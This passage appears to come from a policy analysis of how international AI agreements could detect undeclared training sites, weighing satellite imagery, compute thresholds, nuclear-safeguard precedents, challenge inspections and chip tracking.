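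Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, five include aircraft, and five include monitoring of power consumption. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a group based at the University of Oxford, includes all three, along with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and protection for whistleblowers. The Federation of American Scientists also presents satellite images as one method among several.

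The size of site that satellites need to find depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a stated number of operations. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the limit at 10²⁷, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* at 10²⁵, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at 10²⁴. The next table shows how large a site would have to be to reach each limit in 167 days, with its chips running at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed. It includes 10²⁶ for comparison.

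| Training operations | H100-equivalents needed | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Very probably, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Probably, if the owner isn't hiding it |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | No |

Satellites could therefore be useful for an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but they would add almost nothing if the limit were 10²⁴. The strictest proposal would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is far too small to detect in an image. The row for 10²⁶ is the most awkward, because Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that. A site at the edge of detection could therefore in principle train a model of that class in under six months. Its owner would need more time or more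 chips for experiments beforehand, but better training methods keep reducing the operations needed for a given ability.

Supporters of such agreements often point to nuclear safeguards. States declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check the declarations, look for undeclared activity and prepare inspections. The Natanz enrichment plant in Iran shows how satellite images can work alongside tips and inspections. An Iranian opposition group publicly named the site in August 2002. Outside analysts then located it in commercial satellite images, which gave inspectors a specific place to ask to see, and the agency's inspectors visited in February 2003.

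The nuclear precedent is encouraging for the procedure but less so for physical detection. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and few industries handle the material. AI chips leave no such trace, and thousands of legitimate buildings contain computers. The chips themselves are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, and although inspectors can count them, satellites can't see them.

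Critics of remote sensing argue that an image can't distinguish AI computing from other computing, so a search would turn up cloud data centers and bitcoin mines along with AI sites. This is true of searches that use only images.

The usual reply is that images only have to show inspectors where to go. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which a party can demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. An inspector inside a hall can see within minutes whether it holds AI servers or mining machines. In the earlier example, images reduced 100,000 buildings to 1,100, and a closer look at sharp images might rule out most of the 1,000 false alarms. Inspectors could then concentrate on the remaining undeclared sites. Images can also expose a false declaration. Cooling for 300 MW at a site declared as 100 MW would justify a visit, but cooling for 120 MW would not, because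 the difference is within the estimate's normal error.

However, inspections can cause political problems. An article in War on the Rocks about a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance argues that every added measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. Protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. False alarms would make this worse, so keeping them rare would matter more to such an agreement than having cheap images. A country might tolerate inspectors at its AI data centers but object if they asked to enter a data center run by a bank or the military because its cooling looked suspicious.

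Chip tracking would make the search easier. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from these factories to a monitored site. If that worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips that owners already had when the agreement began.

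The two methods would compensate for each other's weaknesses. Tracking doesn't depend on the size of a building, so it would work for a container with 100 chips, where images fail. Images and informants could be used to look for older chips that left the factory before there was a register. Those chips would gradually wear out, though better training methods could make the surviving ones more useful.

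Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail first as the limit falls. They don't conclude that most research effort should go there, because progress may be easier on tracking chips and monitoring known sites. Their analysis assumes that governments would allow these measures, and it leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after an inspector found a violation.
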